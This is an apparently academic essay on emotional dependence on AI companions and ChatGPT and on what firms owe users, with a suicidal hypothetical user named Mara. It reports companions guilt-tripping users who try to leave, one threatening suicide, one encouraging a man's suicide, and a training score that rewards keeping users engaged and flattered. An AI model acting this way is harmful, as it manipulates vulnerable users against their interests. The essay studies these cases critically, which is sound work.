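Regular use doesn't turn into heavy use for most people. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a four-week trial by the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI in which 981 adults were asked to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. They averaged 5.32 minutes a day, and this barely changed over the month. The heaviest user averaged almost 28 minutes.

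### Attachment and deference

A person can depend on a chatbot for comfort, decisions, or both. Nguyen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Reliance to Overreliance*, looked for both kinds of dependence in 114 chat histories that 110 adult users of Replika and Character.AI donated. They left out histories that consisted only of role-play. At least three annotators read each included history and marked it for 14 behaviours related to overreliance and, separately, for 35 kinds of harm.

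One of the behaviours, called emotional deference, is letting the chatbot settle an emotionally important question. One man asked a chatbot named Psychologist whether he should keep trying to contact a girl he liked, and another user asked whether she was overthinking a problem in her relationship. People ask their friends the same things, and asking is often sensible. Losing trust in one's own judgement is more worrying, but the annotators found that in only two histories. They were looking at feelings and relationships, however, so they would have missed other kinds of dependence, such as letting a chatbot choose one's pension.

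Chen and Hiniker describe one way deference can grow. A woman told her AI companion that she gave up easily when things got hard, and it replied that backing away was a smart way to protect herself. She came to trust it more and asked for its judgement more often. In the MIT and OpenAI trial, people who trusted the chatbot more also tended to be more emotionally dependent on it by the end, though trust may be a result of dependence as well as a cause.

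People can become attached to a chatbot even when they understand what it is. One of the Reddit users knew the chatbot wasn't real but still felt guilty about pursuing someone at school because it seemed to hurt the chatbot. A notice reminding Mara that she is talking to a computer program might therefore do little to weaken her attachment.

### Difficulty leaving

Some AI companions reply in ways that make it awkward to leave. Chen and Hiniker's participants described companions that ended almost every message with another question. A student who said he was tired of studying got a reply asking whether he would stop talking to his companion once his life improved. A woman who planned to delete Replika after her exams had a farewell conversation that made her "second-guess everything". Another woman got a message from her companion saying it would kill itself if she left, and she is now afraid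 to try another one.

Chen and Hiniker call such features *relationship-based deceptive patterns*, designs that benefit the product by using people's impulse to look after a relationship. They argue that companies design companions to keep their users. Their interviews establish that the companions behaved this way, but are weaker evidence of what anyone intended. Another user had created the companion that threatened suicide, basing it on a book character with a mental illness, so the language model may have just been continuing the story.

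The firm's part is clearer in another case. A woman's AI companion would quarrel with her and block her, and she had to win it back. The quarrels used up her free messages for the day, so she had to pay for more to make up with it. Even if nobody planned the quarrels, the firm set the limit and earned money when she reached it.

Leaving can also be hard because the user would lose something she values, whatever the chatbot says. Namvarpour and colleagues quote one user who kept renewing a paid plan because losing access felt unbearable, and another who had a panic attack when they found the site down. Firms can take away a companion that users want to keep. In August 2025 OpenAI made GPT-5 the default model in ChatGPT and removed GPT-4o from the standard menu. Many people had grown attached to GPT-4o's personality, and after an outcry OpenAI restored the model for paying users.

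OpenAI had some warning that ChatGPT users were sensitive to changes in the model's voice or personality. Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025) found this in a November 2024 survey of users, reported in *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*. The heaviest users reported slightly more distress than the others.

### How common dependence is

In the same OpenAI and MIT study, which has the largest sample, Phang and colleagues ran automated classifiers, programs that label text, on more than 3 million ChatGPT conversations to look for signs of loneliness, dependence and affection. They focused on about 6,000 English-speaking users who had at some point been among the day's 1,000 heaviest users of ChatGPT's voice mode. Even in this group, most people triggered most of the classifiers in fewer than 1% of their conversations. The signs appeared regularly only among the top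 tenth, and for a few people they appeared in more than half of their conversations. The researchers also surveyed users, and only a minority of the 4,076 respondents considered ChatGPT a friend.

Nguyen and colleagues report a much higher figure, with at least one behaviour related to overreliance in 72 of the 114 histories (63.2%). But some of these behaviours are quite ordinary, as the counts for seven of them show.

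| Behaviour | Histories | Share of all 114 |
|---|---|---|
| Treating the chatbot as a genuine companion | 58 | 51% |
| Sharing one's private life | 35 | 31% |
| Trusting its personal advice | 22 | 19% |
| Turning to it for comfort | 16 | 14% |
| Letting it settle emotional questions | 13 | 11% |
| Saying one needn't talk to other people | 5 | 4% |
| Returning compulsively | 1 | 1% |

One person was counted as treating the chatbot as a companion after asking it for a story about its life as a spy. Most people would call Mara dependent, but not someone who once asked for a spy story. The lower rows, where the figures range from 1% to 14%, are closer to what people usually mean by dependence.

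Even these figures don't show how many users of companion apps are dependent. People who donate their chats may be unusual, and these donors came from the survey by Hwang and colleagues, so the two studies aren't independent evidence. The chats may also miss some dependence, because only 63 donors' files had usable dates, and half of those covered no more than a few hours, which is too short to show a habit. The Reddit study can't give a rate either, because the researchers searched for posts about attachment and overuse, and inferred the writers' ages from the text.

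Both sets of conversations suggest that dependence is concentrated in a few people. Five of the donated histories contained 60.7% of all the messages that the annotators marked. But ChatGPT had more than 400 million weekly users in early 2025, so if even one in a thousand had been seriously dependent on it, that would have been more than 400,000 people.

### Whether chatbots cause it

In the four-week trial, people who used ChatGPT for longer each day ended up lonelier and more dependent on it, and saw less of other people. Heavier use may not have caused this, because participants chose how long to use ChatGPT, and lonely people may talk to it more. Fang and colleagues accounted for how lonely people were at the start, which helps but doesn't rule this out. For example, a man whose marriage ended in the second week might become lonelier and use ChatGPT more for that reason alone. They also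 didn't measure dependence until participants had used ChatGPT for a week, so they could have missed an early effect.

Average loneliness fell slightly over the four weeks. The trial had no comparison group of people who went without a chatbot, so it cannot show whether the chatbot helped, and Fang and colleagues say that holidays or the season could explain the change. Only 981 of the 2,539 people recruited finished, so those who stayed may have been unusual.

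The researchers did randomly assign people to different versions of ChatGPT, which provides better evidence about the effects of design. Some people typed, some spoke to a neutral voice, and some spoke to a warmer, more expressive one.

| Version | Average daily use |
|---|---|
| Text | 4.35 minutes |
| Neutral voice | 5.56 minutes |
| Engaging voice | 6.16 minutes |

The version people received therefore affected how long they used it, but it is much less clear that the engaging voice made them dependent. Among people who spent similar amounts of time with ChatGPT, those with either voice were slightly less dependent than those who typed, although this advantage faded with heavier use. The comparison is hard to interpret because the voices also led people to spend more time. Still, it is some evidence that a warmer chatbot doesn't always create more dependence. People assigned to discuss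 personal topics also became slightly less dependent than those who could talk about anything.

Emotional signs in the conversations of OpenAI's heaviest users mostly stayed level or declined over time, but increased for a small group. Phang and colleagues couldn't tell whether the chatbot or events in those people's lives had caused the increase.

### Whether it harms people

A person can depend on a chatbot without being harmed, just as a patient can depend on a good clinic. Nguyen and colleagues found harm in 12 of the 114 histories (10.5%), often alongside behaviours related to overreliance. The overlap is partly a matter of definition, because their list of harms includes "dependency" and "attachment", which make up 24 of the 117 instances. Other instances are hard to classify. One man was furious when he told Replika that his wife was cheating on him and it asked for his name, which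 looks like a fault in the product. A woman felt worse after her chatbot suggested a therapist, because she couldn't afford one, but the suggestion looks like reasonable advice to someone in a bad situation.

Chat histories may also fail to show serious harm, such as lost sleep or neglected friends. Some of the Reddit users said they had given up sleep, schoolwork and contact with people. One kept choosing the chatbot over studying for exams that were only days or weeks away. These harms are more serious than a quarrel with Replika, and so are the deaths over which families have sued, but we can't tell from the Reddit posts or the lawsuits how often such harm occurs.

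The benefits are just as hard to measure as the harms, and sometimes the same person experiences both. One woman in the donated chats told her AI companion that it had helped keep her alive, but she also felt guilty about not spending enough time with it and feared that it no longer cared whether she came back. One Reddit user practised romantic conversations with a chatbot and then found the confidence to talk to a crush. Another, shut out of an app for being under age, said the app had helped with mental health problems. Taking the chatbot away would protect such people from some harm but expose them to other harm.

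### What firms can foresee and detect

These findings matter for firms' duties even though the evidence on cause is weak. A firm with millions of users can't know in advance which of them will become dependent, but it can now expect that some will. Similarly, the managers of a swimming pool hire a lifeguard without knowing which swimmers will get into trouble. Firm B could have expected that someone like Mara would come to need an app that remembered her confidences and talked to her every day.

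Firm B may also have *encouraged* Mara's dependence, depending on what it built. Memory can keep people coming back because it improves the advice. A reply that makes Mara feel guilty for going to bed doesn't help her, and a firm that keeps such replies because they lengthen conversations is closer to the water company than to the dialysis clinic. The trial is good evidence that design affects how long people use a chatbot. The evidence that firms make it hard to leave comes mostly from interviews and Reddit posts, which are enough to establish that this happens to some people. A firm could easily check whether its own product does this.

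Firms can also see things that their users can't. Mara knows roughly how often she opens the app, but not how she compares with other users or whether her messages have changed over six months. OpenAI's classifiers labelled millions of conversations without anyone reading them. Nguyen and colleagues found that freely available models could recognise 12 of their 14 behaviours reasonably well, but never detected the other two, which were returning compulsively and saying that one needn't talk to other people. Those two were the rarest in the sample and probably among the most worrying.

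Detection is also harder in practice than in these tests, in which one message in five contained the behaviour. Suppose a classifier catches 90% of real cases and wrongly flags 5% of other messages. In 1,000 messages of which 200 are real cases, it flags 180 correctly and 40 wrongly, so about 82% of the flagged messages are real cases. If only 10 of the 1,000 are real cases, it flags 9 correctly and about 50 wrongly, and the share falls to about 15%.

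A firm therefore shouldn't do anything drastic because of one message. Nguyen and colleagues recommend responding to patterns that recur and build up, and taking stronger measures only as the risk grows. If Mara told the app one evening that it was the only one who understood her, Firm B would have learned very little. If over three months she doubled her time on the app, stopped mentioning her friends and began asking it whether to answer their messages, the firm would have good reason to think something was wrong, though Mara might put the changes down to a busy winter.

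## Whether an AI system can itself owe protection

On the vulnerability model, only an agent with an effective choice about whether harm occurs can have a protective duty, which is why the ranger has one and the avalanche doesn't. Suppose that at 3 a.m. Mara writes to her app that she sees no reason to go on. Her sister is asleep, and nobody at the three firms is reading. Only the AI system, meaning the model together with the instructions and features Firm B has built around it, can answer her in time. A person in that position would plainly have a duty to respond. It is much less clear whether the system has an effective choice, as the ranger does.

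### What it takes to bear a duty

The system's reply could make a real difference to Mara, but it is harder to say that the system *chooses* it. Keshet (2026) explains in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing* that a language model calculates a probability for each possible next word or word fragment, and that a random draw usually picks one. If Mara sent the same message twice, she might get a warm reply and then a cold one, which Keshet attributes to chance rather than choice. That seems right, but developers can turn the randomness off so that the model always picks the most likely word, and Keshet wouldn't say that this makes it choose. He also accepts that free action needn't be unpredictable. His argument therefore depends less on sampling than on whether a model understands anything.

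Keshet distinguishes states that mean something to whoever has them from states that mean something only to observers. A woman who thinks there is a dog in the yard is mistaken if there isn't one, but a thermometer that shows 22°C in a freezing room is only faulty. He considers language models to be like the thermometer, because they learn statistical patterns in text. He adds that someone who breaks a promise can recognise the failure as her own, while a model has no point of view from which to do this.

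However, his account of training, in which models learn from human text and not from their own output, is incomplete, because developers also have models generate answers and reward the better ones. This doesn't prove that a model understands Mara, but it makes understanding harder to rule out based on training alone. *Asymmetric Communication* (2026) describes a more accommodating group of philosophers, who hold that a sufficiently complex AI system could in principle have the capacities that moral agency requires.

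Véliz (2021), in *Moral zombies*, argues that nothing can understand moral reasons without sentience, which she defines as at least the capacity to feel pleasure and pain. If a woman tells a creature that has never felt pain that it is standing on her foot, it may step off, but Véliz doubts that it does so for the reason the woman gave. Véliz also wrote that people can only program an algorithm and can't persuade it. This is less obvious now that Mara can argue with her app and get a different answer. But a model may change its answer without understanding why her reasons matter. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that models can answer from several incompatible moral perspectives and have no stable one of their own. Current systems can explain why a message like Mara's is urgent. Whether they understand the explanation depends partly on a dispute about consciousness,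 and better answers alone won't settle that dispute.

In *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, Christian List (2021) requires anyone we hold responsible to be able to make moral judgements and act on them, to have the information needed for those judgements, and to control which option they take. Mara's app has some information and some control. It can read what she typed, but it can't hear whether she is crying or find out whether she has already phoned someone. It can only write back, unless Firm B gave it a way to alert people. A nurse answering a text line from a locked office would have similar limits, and would still have to do what she could.

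Véliz thinks that algorithms lack a deeper kind of control, because they can't reject the goals people give them. Her example is an algorithm that finds vulnerable customers for expensive, low-quality colleges and can't leave for more ethical work. Today's chatbots refuse some instructions, but their developers trained them to refuse and could train them to comply.

Current systems do worst at answering for what they have done. Véliz says that locking a robot in a cell would be theatre, since the robot wouldn't value its freedom. An app can apologise to Mara, and Firm A can retrain the model, but this is closer to repairing a lift than to punishing a negligent engineer. Punishment is partly meant to change behaviour, and retraining arguably does that well, but Mara's family would probably also want someone to explain what happened and make amends.

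Care ethicists would add that the system has to care about Mara, and there is little evidence that it does. But a protective duty doesn't seem to require caring. A lifeguard who dislikes swimmers must still rescue them. Véliz points out that psychopaths can discuss moral arguments without feeling remorse or sympathy, and takes this as evidence that intelligence doesn't guarantee moral agency. Courts still convict psychopaths, but a psychopath can at least suffer, so he has something to lose when others hold him to account.

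### Tools, agents and legal actors

Véliz and Keshet conclude that AI systems are instruments and that responsibility stays with the people and institutions that make and use them. Current law treats AI systems the same way. According to *Operational Agency* (2026), an AI system is property and bears no duties, and *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) explains that its actions are legally traced to people and companies.

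Floridi and Sanders (2004), in *On the Morality of Artificial Agents*, require much less. They count something as an agent if it responds to its surroundings, can change its state without a prompt, and can change the rules by which it does so. It is a moral agent if its actions can be good or evil, even if it has no free will, mental states or responsibility. Mara's app could qualify if it answers her, sends her a message in the morning and adapts to what she tells it. Floridi and Sanders call an agent good if all its actions respect some threshold, and evil if any of them violates it. If the threshold were never to encourage self-harm, a single reply that encouraged it would make the app evil.

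This could be a useful way to decide which systems to withdraw. Véliz objects that it makes no sense to call something a moral agent unless we can hold it responsible. Even if she is wrong about the term "moral agent", Floridi and Sanders deliberately separate agency from responsibility. We can therefore use their account to identify the app as a source of harm, but not to show that Mara has a claim against it.

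List compares AI systems with organisations. In 1987 the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* sank in the English Channel and almost two hundred people died. An inquiry found sloppiness throughout the ferry company, yet the law held nobody adequately responsible. List thinks the company itself could have been held responsible for its procedures. An organisation can pursue goals, consider moral objections through an ethics committee, and act on the committee's conclusions. If a set of offices and rules can do this, he sees no reason in principle why an electronic system couldn't.

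List didn't claim that any AI system had yet reached this point. Today's chatbots can discuss their conduct at length, but their explanations may not describe what actually produced a reply. List also discusses a weakness in his comparison with companies. A company's ethics committee consists of people who already understand moral reasons, and an AI system has no such members. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Collective Responsibility* (2005) reports that some philosophers doubt that even companies can deserve blame, since companies aren't conscious. But if Mara complains to Firm B, someone there can feel ashamed and act differently.

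In *Law-Following AI*, O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) propose that the law impose duties on AI agents without treating them as persons. The law would treat an agent's actions as the agent's own and judge whether they violated the agent's duties. The law already protects young children and people in comas while imposing few or no duties on them, so O'Keefe and colleagues argue that it could also impose duties on something that has no rights. They acknowledge that slavery is the main historical precedent for this, and reject it as a model. They hold that a system can have legal duties if it can reason about the law and adjust its behaviour accordingly.

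They have in mind future agents that can do any computer-based task as well as a human expert, especially in government. For Mara's app, someone would first have to decide which human duties to copy. In many places a passer-by has no legal duty to rescue a stranger, while a therapist has legal duties to a suicidal patient. If the law treated the app as a passer-by, the app could obey the law and still do almost nothing for her. Hernandez Delgado (2025), in *The Law-Following AI Framework*, asks the more practical question of whether developers can technically build agents that reliably obey the law.

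### Owing protection and merely providing it

A legislature can give an AI system a legal duty by passing a statute, but this wouldn't show that the system has a moral duty. *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) points out that an AI agent's behaviour will comply with the law or break it, whatever legal status the agent has. Something can likewise protect people without owing them protection. A guide dog that stops its owner from stepping in front of a bus protects him. If it failed, he might complain to the school that trained it, but he wouldn't think the dog had broken a duty.

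Developers already build systems to behave in certain ways. O'Keefe and colleagues report that Anthropic trains its chatbot, Claude, on written principles, and that OpenAI's Model Spec, its guidelines for model behavior, requires its models to obey the law. Firm A could similarly train its model to respond carefully whenever a user mentions suicide.

Véliz borrows the philosopher James Moor's distinction between implicit and explicit ethical agents. A cash machine is an implicit ethical agent because its designers had ethics in mind. An explicit ethical agent can identify ethical problems and work out what to do for ethical reasons. A chatbot looks more like an explicit agent than a cash machine does, since nobody wrote its reply to Mara in advance. Véliz would say it still isn't one, because it feels nothing.

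While Mara is waiting for an answer, a good reply matters more to her than whether the system owes her one. Whether it has a duty to her would become important if Firm B instructed it to change the subject whenever a user mentioned suicide. A nurse given that order would still have a duty to her patient and ought to disobey. If the system merely behaves as if it had a duty, the instruction ends that behaviour, and only the firm has wronged Mara. In that case, the protection she gets from the app lasts only as long as the firm keeps providing it.

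### What the firms must do before 3 a.m.

On the evidence so far, the app probably doesn't owe Mara a reply. The app affects what happens to her, but it isn't clear that it understands why this matters, and it can't answer for what it does. So it might seem that nobody has a duty at 3 a.m., because no human can respond in time.

But people can act earlier. A hotel owner who sleeps across town can't put out a fire at night, so she has to install sprinklers. The sprinklers owe the guests nothing, and it is all the more important that she install good ones because nothing else can act in time. Likewise, before a suicidal user writes to its app, Firm B has to decide how the app should respond and test whether it does.

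Voinea, Register and colleagues (2026), in *The Sorrows of Young Chatbot Users*, also conclude that AI companies are morally responsible for broadly foreseeable harm from their chatbots, although they can't fully control the output. They compare chatbots with novels and video games. After Goethe published *The Sorrows of Young Werther* in 1774, there were reports of suicides among young men who had read it. Goethe couldn't alter the copies they had read, whereas a game developer can release an update. An AI company has less control over what a chatbot writes than a novelist has over a book, but it can monitor conversations and change the product while people are using it.

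A Belgian man took his own life after a chatbot encouraged him to. It is hard to know how much the chatbot contributed to his death. But a firm doesn't have to be sure that its product would cause a suicide before it takes precautions against one.

### When everyone was careful

Even if Firm B takes every reasonable precaution, the app could still send Mara a terrible reply that nobody could have foreseen. This might leave what List and others call a *responsibility gap*. List adapts a definition from the philosopher Johannes Himmelreich, on which a gap occurs when something that isn't a responsible agent does harm, nobody else is fully responsible for the harm, and a person who had done the same thing would have been. The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in 2004 that machines that learn create such gaps because their makers can't predict what they will do.

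List doubts that unpredictability is enough to excuse the makers, and he seems right. If a man lets an untrained dog loose in a playground, he can't predict which child it will bite, and that is partly why we blame him. But List thinks some gaps in responsibility could remain even when everyone has been diligent. He would therefore allow autonomous systems to make high-stakes decisions only if the systems are fit to be held responsible or their legal representatives take on the responsibility. *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence and Liability*, a reply to List, argues that requiring moral AI is too demanding. It adds that an agreement to transfer liability can plausibly fill a gap only where independent reasons already exist to hold a group responsible.

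List also suggests *strict liability*, under which owners or operators pay for the harm a system does even if they weren't at fault, as food companies sometimes must. Mara could then get compensation without showing that anyone had been careless. This may be the fairest solution when the harm is nobody's fault, since the firms earn money from the app and can buy insurance more easily than she can.

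In any case, the gap concerns blame for what has already happened. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy contrasts this with forward-looking responsibility, which concerns what an agent should do to remedy a harm and prevent another. Even if nobody deserves blame for the reply Mara got, Firm B's duty to protect still requires it to try to help her once it finds out, and to stop the app from sending such a reply to anyone else.

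### Whether a duty of the system would excuse the firms

Suppose the sceptics are wrong, and the system does owe Mara protection. That duty would not by itself leave the firms with less to do. Ben had less to do for the swimmer while he could count on Cora, whether she acted out of duty or for fun. Similarly, a hospital can leave a baby's temperature to a good thermostat as well as to a good nurse. Either way, it has to choose carefully, check that the arrangement works, and step in if it doesn't. If the app reliably responds well to suicidal users, Firm B may need fewer people on call at night, whether or not the app also has a duty to respond.

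O'Keefe and colleagues likewise want an AI agent's legal duties to complement the liability of its developers, deployers and users. List argues that creating an agent doesn't automatically make someone responsible for all its actions, just as parents normally aren't responsible for what their adult child does. Unlike parents, though, the firms can quickly retrain the app and charge a monthly fee for its advice, so they resemble the adult child's employer more than his parents.

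Greater independence might weaken that comparison. *Ethics of Designing Artificial Agents* (2008) asks whether a program that rewrites itself could become so autonomous that its designer was no longer responsible for it. The designer would still have chosen to release a program that could do this.

Véliz worries that if we treat algorithms as moral agents, the people behind them will escape blame and become reckless. List agrees that nobody should get away with causing harm because "the algorithm did it". This concern is a good reason not to let people use the system's duty as an excuse, but it doesn't show that the system has no duty. List also warns against the opposite mistake, since wanting someone to blame for a hurricane's damage doesn't make the hurricane responsible.

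A more direct argument is that nobody can hand a duty to something that can't be held to account. However, people can have duties that nobody can enforce. A man with a day to live is beyond the reach of any court, but he ought to keep a promise he made that morning. So a lack of accountability may not prevent the app from *having* a duty.

Firm B cannot use the app to get rid of its own responsibility. If a father leaves his daughter with a babysitter, the babysitter becomes responsible for what happens that evening, though he must still choose the babysitter carefully. If he leaves his daughter with only a baby monitor, he has handed over the listening but remains as responsible as before. Similarly, Firm B can hand the task of replying to Mara to an AI system, but it remains as responsible as before.

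The firm might try to make the system accountable by giving it assets. *Law at the Speed of AI* reports the legal scholar Shawn Bayern's argument that existing company statutes allow an algorithm to direct a limited liability company. Suppose Firm B put the app in such a company and left £500 in its bank account. Mara could sue the company, but she would get little from it, and the risk of losing £500 would give nobody much reason to be careful. The legal scholar Lynn LoPucki warns that algorithms could use such companies to operate beyond the effective reach of regulation. Mara would be better off if the company had millions of pounds and good insurance, but Firm B would still control the model's instructions and have to make them safe.

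## What an AI provider owes the users who rely on it

Firm B affects Mara through decisions it makes outside any single conversation, such as how warm the app sounds, how much it remembers and how the next version will behave. Lange (2026) argues in *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation* that a firm with this much control over people who rely on it can become their *fiduciary*, as a trustee is for the people whose money she manages. If he is right, such a firm owes its users more than protection from harm. Lange uses "developer" to mean whichever firm controls the relevant feature, so in Mara's case his argument mostly concerns Firm B.

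### From reliance to an undertaking

Lange begins with three features of the relationship between users and the firm behind an AI assistant. The firm has continuing *discretionary control* over things that matter greatly to a user, such as her mental health, her time and her ability to make decisions. She is *vulnerable* to how the firm uses this control, because she can't inspect its training data or tests to find out whether the assistant serves her interests. She can change her settings, keep things to herself or leave, but this won't protect her from decisions the firm makes for its own reasons. Her *reliance* also grows, since every conversation adds to what she would lose by leaving.

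Goodin would probably think that users' reliance on a provider gives it a duty to protect them. But Lange points out that control over someone's central interests isn't enough to make a firm that person's fiduciary. Employers have such control over their employees but aren't normally their fiduciaries. Unlike a trustee, a factory owner may run the business for his own profit, even if a worker of twenty years would struggle to find another job.

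For Lange, the difference is an *undertaking*. A fiduciary has agreed, expressly or by implication, to act in someone else's interest, and that person reasonably relies on the agreement. He thinks AI firms make such an undertaking through design. An app that remembers Mara's worries and asks about them the next day presents itself in every conversation as being on her side. Lange adds that fiduciary law typically treats such undertakings as binding even if the written terms disclaim them.

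An undertaking is stronger if the firm built the product for support or sensitive advice, if the product invites people to confide in it, and if it is designed for long-term use. A companion app has all three features, while a currency converter has none. Lange thinks a general-purpose assistant also has all three once someone has used it for months and given it a lot of personal information. On his account, a firm either is a fiduciary or isn't, but its duties are more demanding when the undertaking is stronger.

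This account combines vulnerability with something close to consent. Mara can't make Firm B her fiduciary just by coming to need it, because the firm must first invite her reliance. This requirement answers the voluntarist's worry about duties that other people impose on us. Once the firm has invited her reliance, her vulnerability helps explain why it owes her more than is in the terms of service.

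Still, inviting reliance isn't quite the same as consenting. Simmons requires consent to be intentional, and although Firm B meant the app to sound caring, it may never have meant to take on a duty. Lange's view seems fairer here, because a man who puts on a white coat and sits beside a hospital bed can't complain that the patient took him for a doctor.

A provider's duties are harder to determine when users trust its system without being invited to. In *AI Fiduciaries and the Law*, Marks places AI systems on a spectrum from those that firms market as therapists or advisers to those that users credit with an authority the firms never claimed for them. The recipe app is near the second end. Its owner is probably not a fiduciary for users who ask about chest pain, but a duty to protect them may still require a clear warning.

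Marks also argues that an AI system can create a fiduciary duty by what it says. Suppose the recipe app tells a frightened man that he can count on it for medical advice. Nobody at the firm chose those words, so this looks much less like the firm consenting to a duty. It would be reasonable to hold the firm to the app's words if it could have foreseen and prevented such statements.

### Loyalty, care, candour and good faith

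Lange takes four duties from fiduciary law and business ethics, and holds that a firm can breach each of them without harming anyone.

*Loyalty* requires the firm to use its control in the user's interest and not to put its own interests first, though it may still make a profit. Lange gives the example of a trustee who invests the trust's money in a venture from which she personally profits. She breaches her duty even if the investment does well, because her beneficiaries can't rely on a judgement she made with her own profit at stake. Firm B would breach its duty in the same way if it based the app's response to loneliness on what kept people subscribing, even if that response helped Mara. Lange suggests, among other remedies, separating the staff responsible for keeping subscribers from those who decide how the app treats them.

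*Care* requires competent judgement, which includes finding out what one needs to know. Mara may not notice that the app has been agreeing with increasingly odd beliefs for six months, but the firm could see this in its records. Lange holds that a firm that could detect such patterns but doesn't look is in breach even if no one is harmed, much as a night watchman who sleeps through a quiet shift has failed to do his job.

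The remedy is to monitor conversations across many users, although, as Lange notes, this also gives the firm more power over them. If the firm says that monitoring would cost too much, he wants independent reviewers to examine its figures. The firm may also have built the app so that nobody can read the conversations, which is a good excuse if it wanted to protect users' privacy but not if it wanted to avoid finding out about harm.

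*Candour* requires the firm to tell users what they need to know to protect themselves, at the start and when something important changes. If the app tells Mara it will always be there for her, while the firm keeps the right to close it next month, the firm has misled her even if the app never closes. The firm should make sure the app makes only promises that the firm is prepared to keep. Lange doesn't think a warning on the first day is enough for a persistent fault such as flattery, because people forget the warning or assume that a particular compliment is sincere, so the app itself has to be candid.

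*Good faith* limits the grounds on which a firm may change a product that people already use. Lange imagines a firm that makes its assistant resist users' requests more often because it thinks this is good for them. The firm expects to lose business, announces the change in advance and explains why, so it has been loyal, careful and candid. But some users had set up the assistant to work in a particular way, and the firm has replaced their choice with its own idea of how they should use it. Lange compares the firm to a trustee who invests well but picks investments to suit her ideology. The firm could avoid the problem by making the new behaviour optional. It may still make changes that the law requires or that prevent abuse, as long as that is its real reason.

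The duty of good faith is the most doubtful of the four. Lange gives firms wide freedom over a product's first design but says they have no authority to impose a new one on existing users. A firm that learned its old design was bad for people could then protect new customers more easily than those who had relied on it longest. He also says a change made for users' own good needs a stronger justification and an internal review, which seems a more workable rule than a ban.

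A firm can wrong Mara without harming her, even though Goodin's principle is about preventing harm. She can't check each of the firm's decisions to find the harmful ones. If she had grounds for complaint only after a bad decision had hurt her, the duty would do little to protect her. Her vulnerability is therefore a reason for stricter rules about how the firm decides.

### Training a model to bring people back

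Fiduciary law requires a fiduciary to eliminate a conflict of interest if she can. If she can't, she must neutralise it so that it doesn't affect her judgement. If she can do neither, she must stop the activity that creates the conflict.

Lange applies this rule to firms that train AI models to keep people engaged. During training, developers reward a model for replies that score well. Suppose a user says at midnight that she is tired, and Firm B compares two replies. Reviewers rate each reply out of 10 for how well it serves her, and the firm adds a point for every 10% of users who return the next day (these figures are invented).

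| Reply | Reviewers' rating | Users who return | Training score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wishes her good night | 8 | 60% | 14 |
| Asks what is worrying her | 6 | 90% | 15 |

The reviewers prefer the first reply, but training on the combined score favours the second, so the model can learn to keep tired people awake without anyone at the firm deciding that it should.

Firm B could take the return rate out of the score, but it would still earn more if Mara renewed her subscription, and this might influence the managers who choose which version to release. To counter that influence, it could separate the teams, have outsiders review its training, keep records of its decisions and make particular people answerable for them.

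These measures won't help much if the return rate stays in the score. A financial adviser can at least try to set aside her commission, which is separate from her advice, but the firm's interest has shaped the model's replies themselves. Lange concludes that if a firm can't separate its interest from the advice, it must stop the conflicted activity. In this example, the firm must stop training on the combined score, though it could keep the app running.

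Removing the return rate wouldn't stop the app from flattering people, because users and reviewers often give high ratings to replies that agree with them, whatever the firm's business model. Lange treats this first as a failure of care, since the firm is relying on a poor measure of what is good for users. It becomes disloyal if the firm knows about the problem and leaves it alone because fixing it would reduce engagement. A firm may still count how many users come back, just as a dentist may be pleased when patients return, but it shouldn't reward the model for bringing them back by whatever means work.

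Outsiders can't easily tell how firms handle such conflicts. *Do Chatbot Developers Act Responsibly toward their Users?* (2026) compared the websites of OpenAI, Google, xAI and DeepSeek in December 2025. None named the staff member, manager or director accountable for responsible AI. The firms may have such people, but a user with a complaint couldn't find out from the websites who they were.

### Information fiduciaries and their critics

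Before people began confiding in today's chatbots, the legal scholar Jack Balkin argued in *Information Fiduciaries and the First Amendment* (2016) that many online services owe special fiduciary duties to the people whose information they hold. In the abstract, he explains that doctors and lawyers encourage clients to confide in them, and that the clients can't easily check how their information is used. Online firms also ask for trust while keeping their operations secret. Balkin expected their duties to be narrower than a doctor's and to depend on the kind of trust each business encourages. In a passage that TeachPrivacy quotes, he bases the duties partly on the firms' "special power over others", which is close to Goodin's view.

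Khan and Pozen (2019), in *A Skeptical View of Information Fiduciaries*, agree that the law should intervene but doubt that this is the right way to do it. Their own summary of the article gives several reasons, with Facebook as the main example:

- Facebook's directors already owe duties to its shareholders, and what is good for users is often bad for shareholders. Only advertisers pay the company, so it has little reason to put users first.
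- A doctor needs sensitive information to treat a patient, but Facebook doesn't need to track people in order to connect them with their friends.
- Clients usually understand and accept the main terms of a fiduciary relationship, while surveys suggested that most Facebook users didn't know the company classified their interests.
- The harm comes largely from Facebook's business model and market dominance, and calling the company a fiduciary could distract lawmakers from changing either.

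The last point worried them, and a proposal by Balkin and Jonathan Zittrain shows why. Pozen explains in an interview with the Los Angeles Review of Books that the proposal would let companies choose to become fiduciaries under a federal law, which would then override many state privacy laws. Users could end up with less legal protection than before.

In *A General Defense of Information Fiduciaries*, Tuch answers the point about shareholders by noting that corporate law requires directors to obey other laws, including any that create duties to users. For example, the asset manager BlackRock managed $8.68 trillion for its customers at the end of 2020 and often acted as their fiduciary, though its directors also owed loyalty to shareholders. Tuch adds that a strong temptation to exploit people is often the reason for imposing fiduciary duties. This is a good answer once the law has created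 the duty, but it is less helpful to a director who believes her company has a moral duty to users and faces shareholders who want higher profits.

Lange replies by claiming less than Balkin. He applies fiduciary duties only to AI assistants that people use over long periods, and concentrates on how firms should organise themselves. This avoids several of the objections. Mara pays for the app, so advertisers aren't its only source of income, although a subscription still gives the firm a reason to keep her subscribed. An adviser also needs to know about her troubles, while Facebook doesn't. Marks similarly argues that platforms lacked the defined purpose and trust-based vulnerability that fiduciary law requires, while AI systems sold as advisers or companions cultivate both.

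The narrower scope does less to address the worry about market power. Lange says the duties he proposes should add to regulation and competition policy, not replace them. But he admits firms might adopt his measures and claim to have complied while leaving the conflict of interest intact. A lawmaker who wanted to avoid a fight with a large AI company might welcome that claim.

### Responsibility from control after release

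Voinea and colleagues hold AI companies responsible because the companies can keep monitoring and changing a chatbot after its release. Without calling the companies fiduciaries, they start from the more ordinary duty to avoid acts or omissions that a reasonably prudent person could foresee would contribute to harm.

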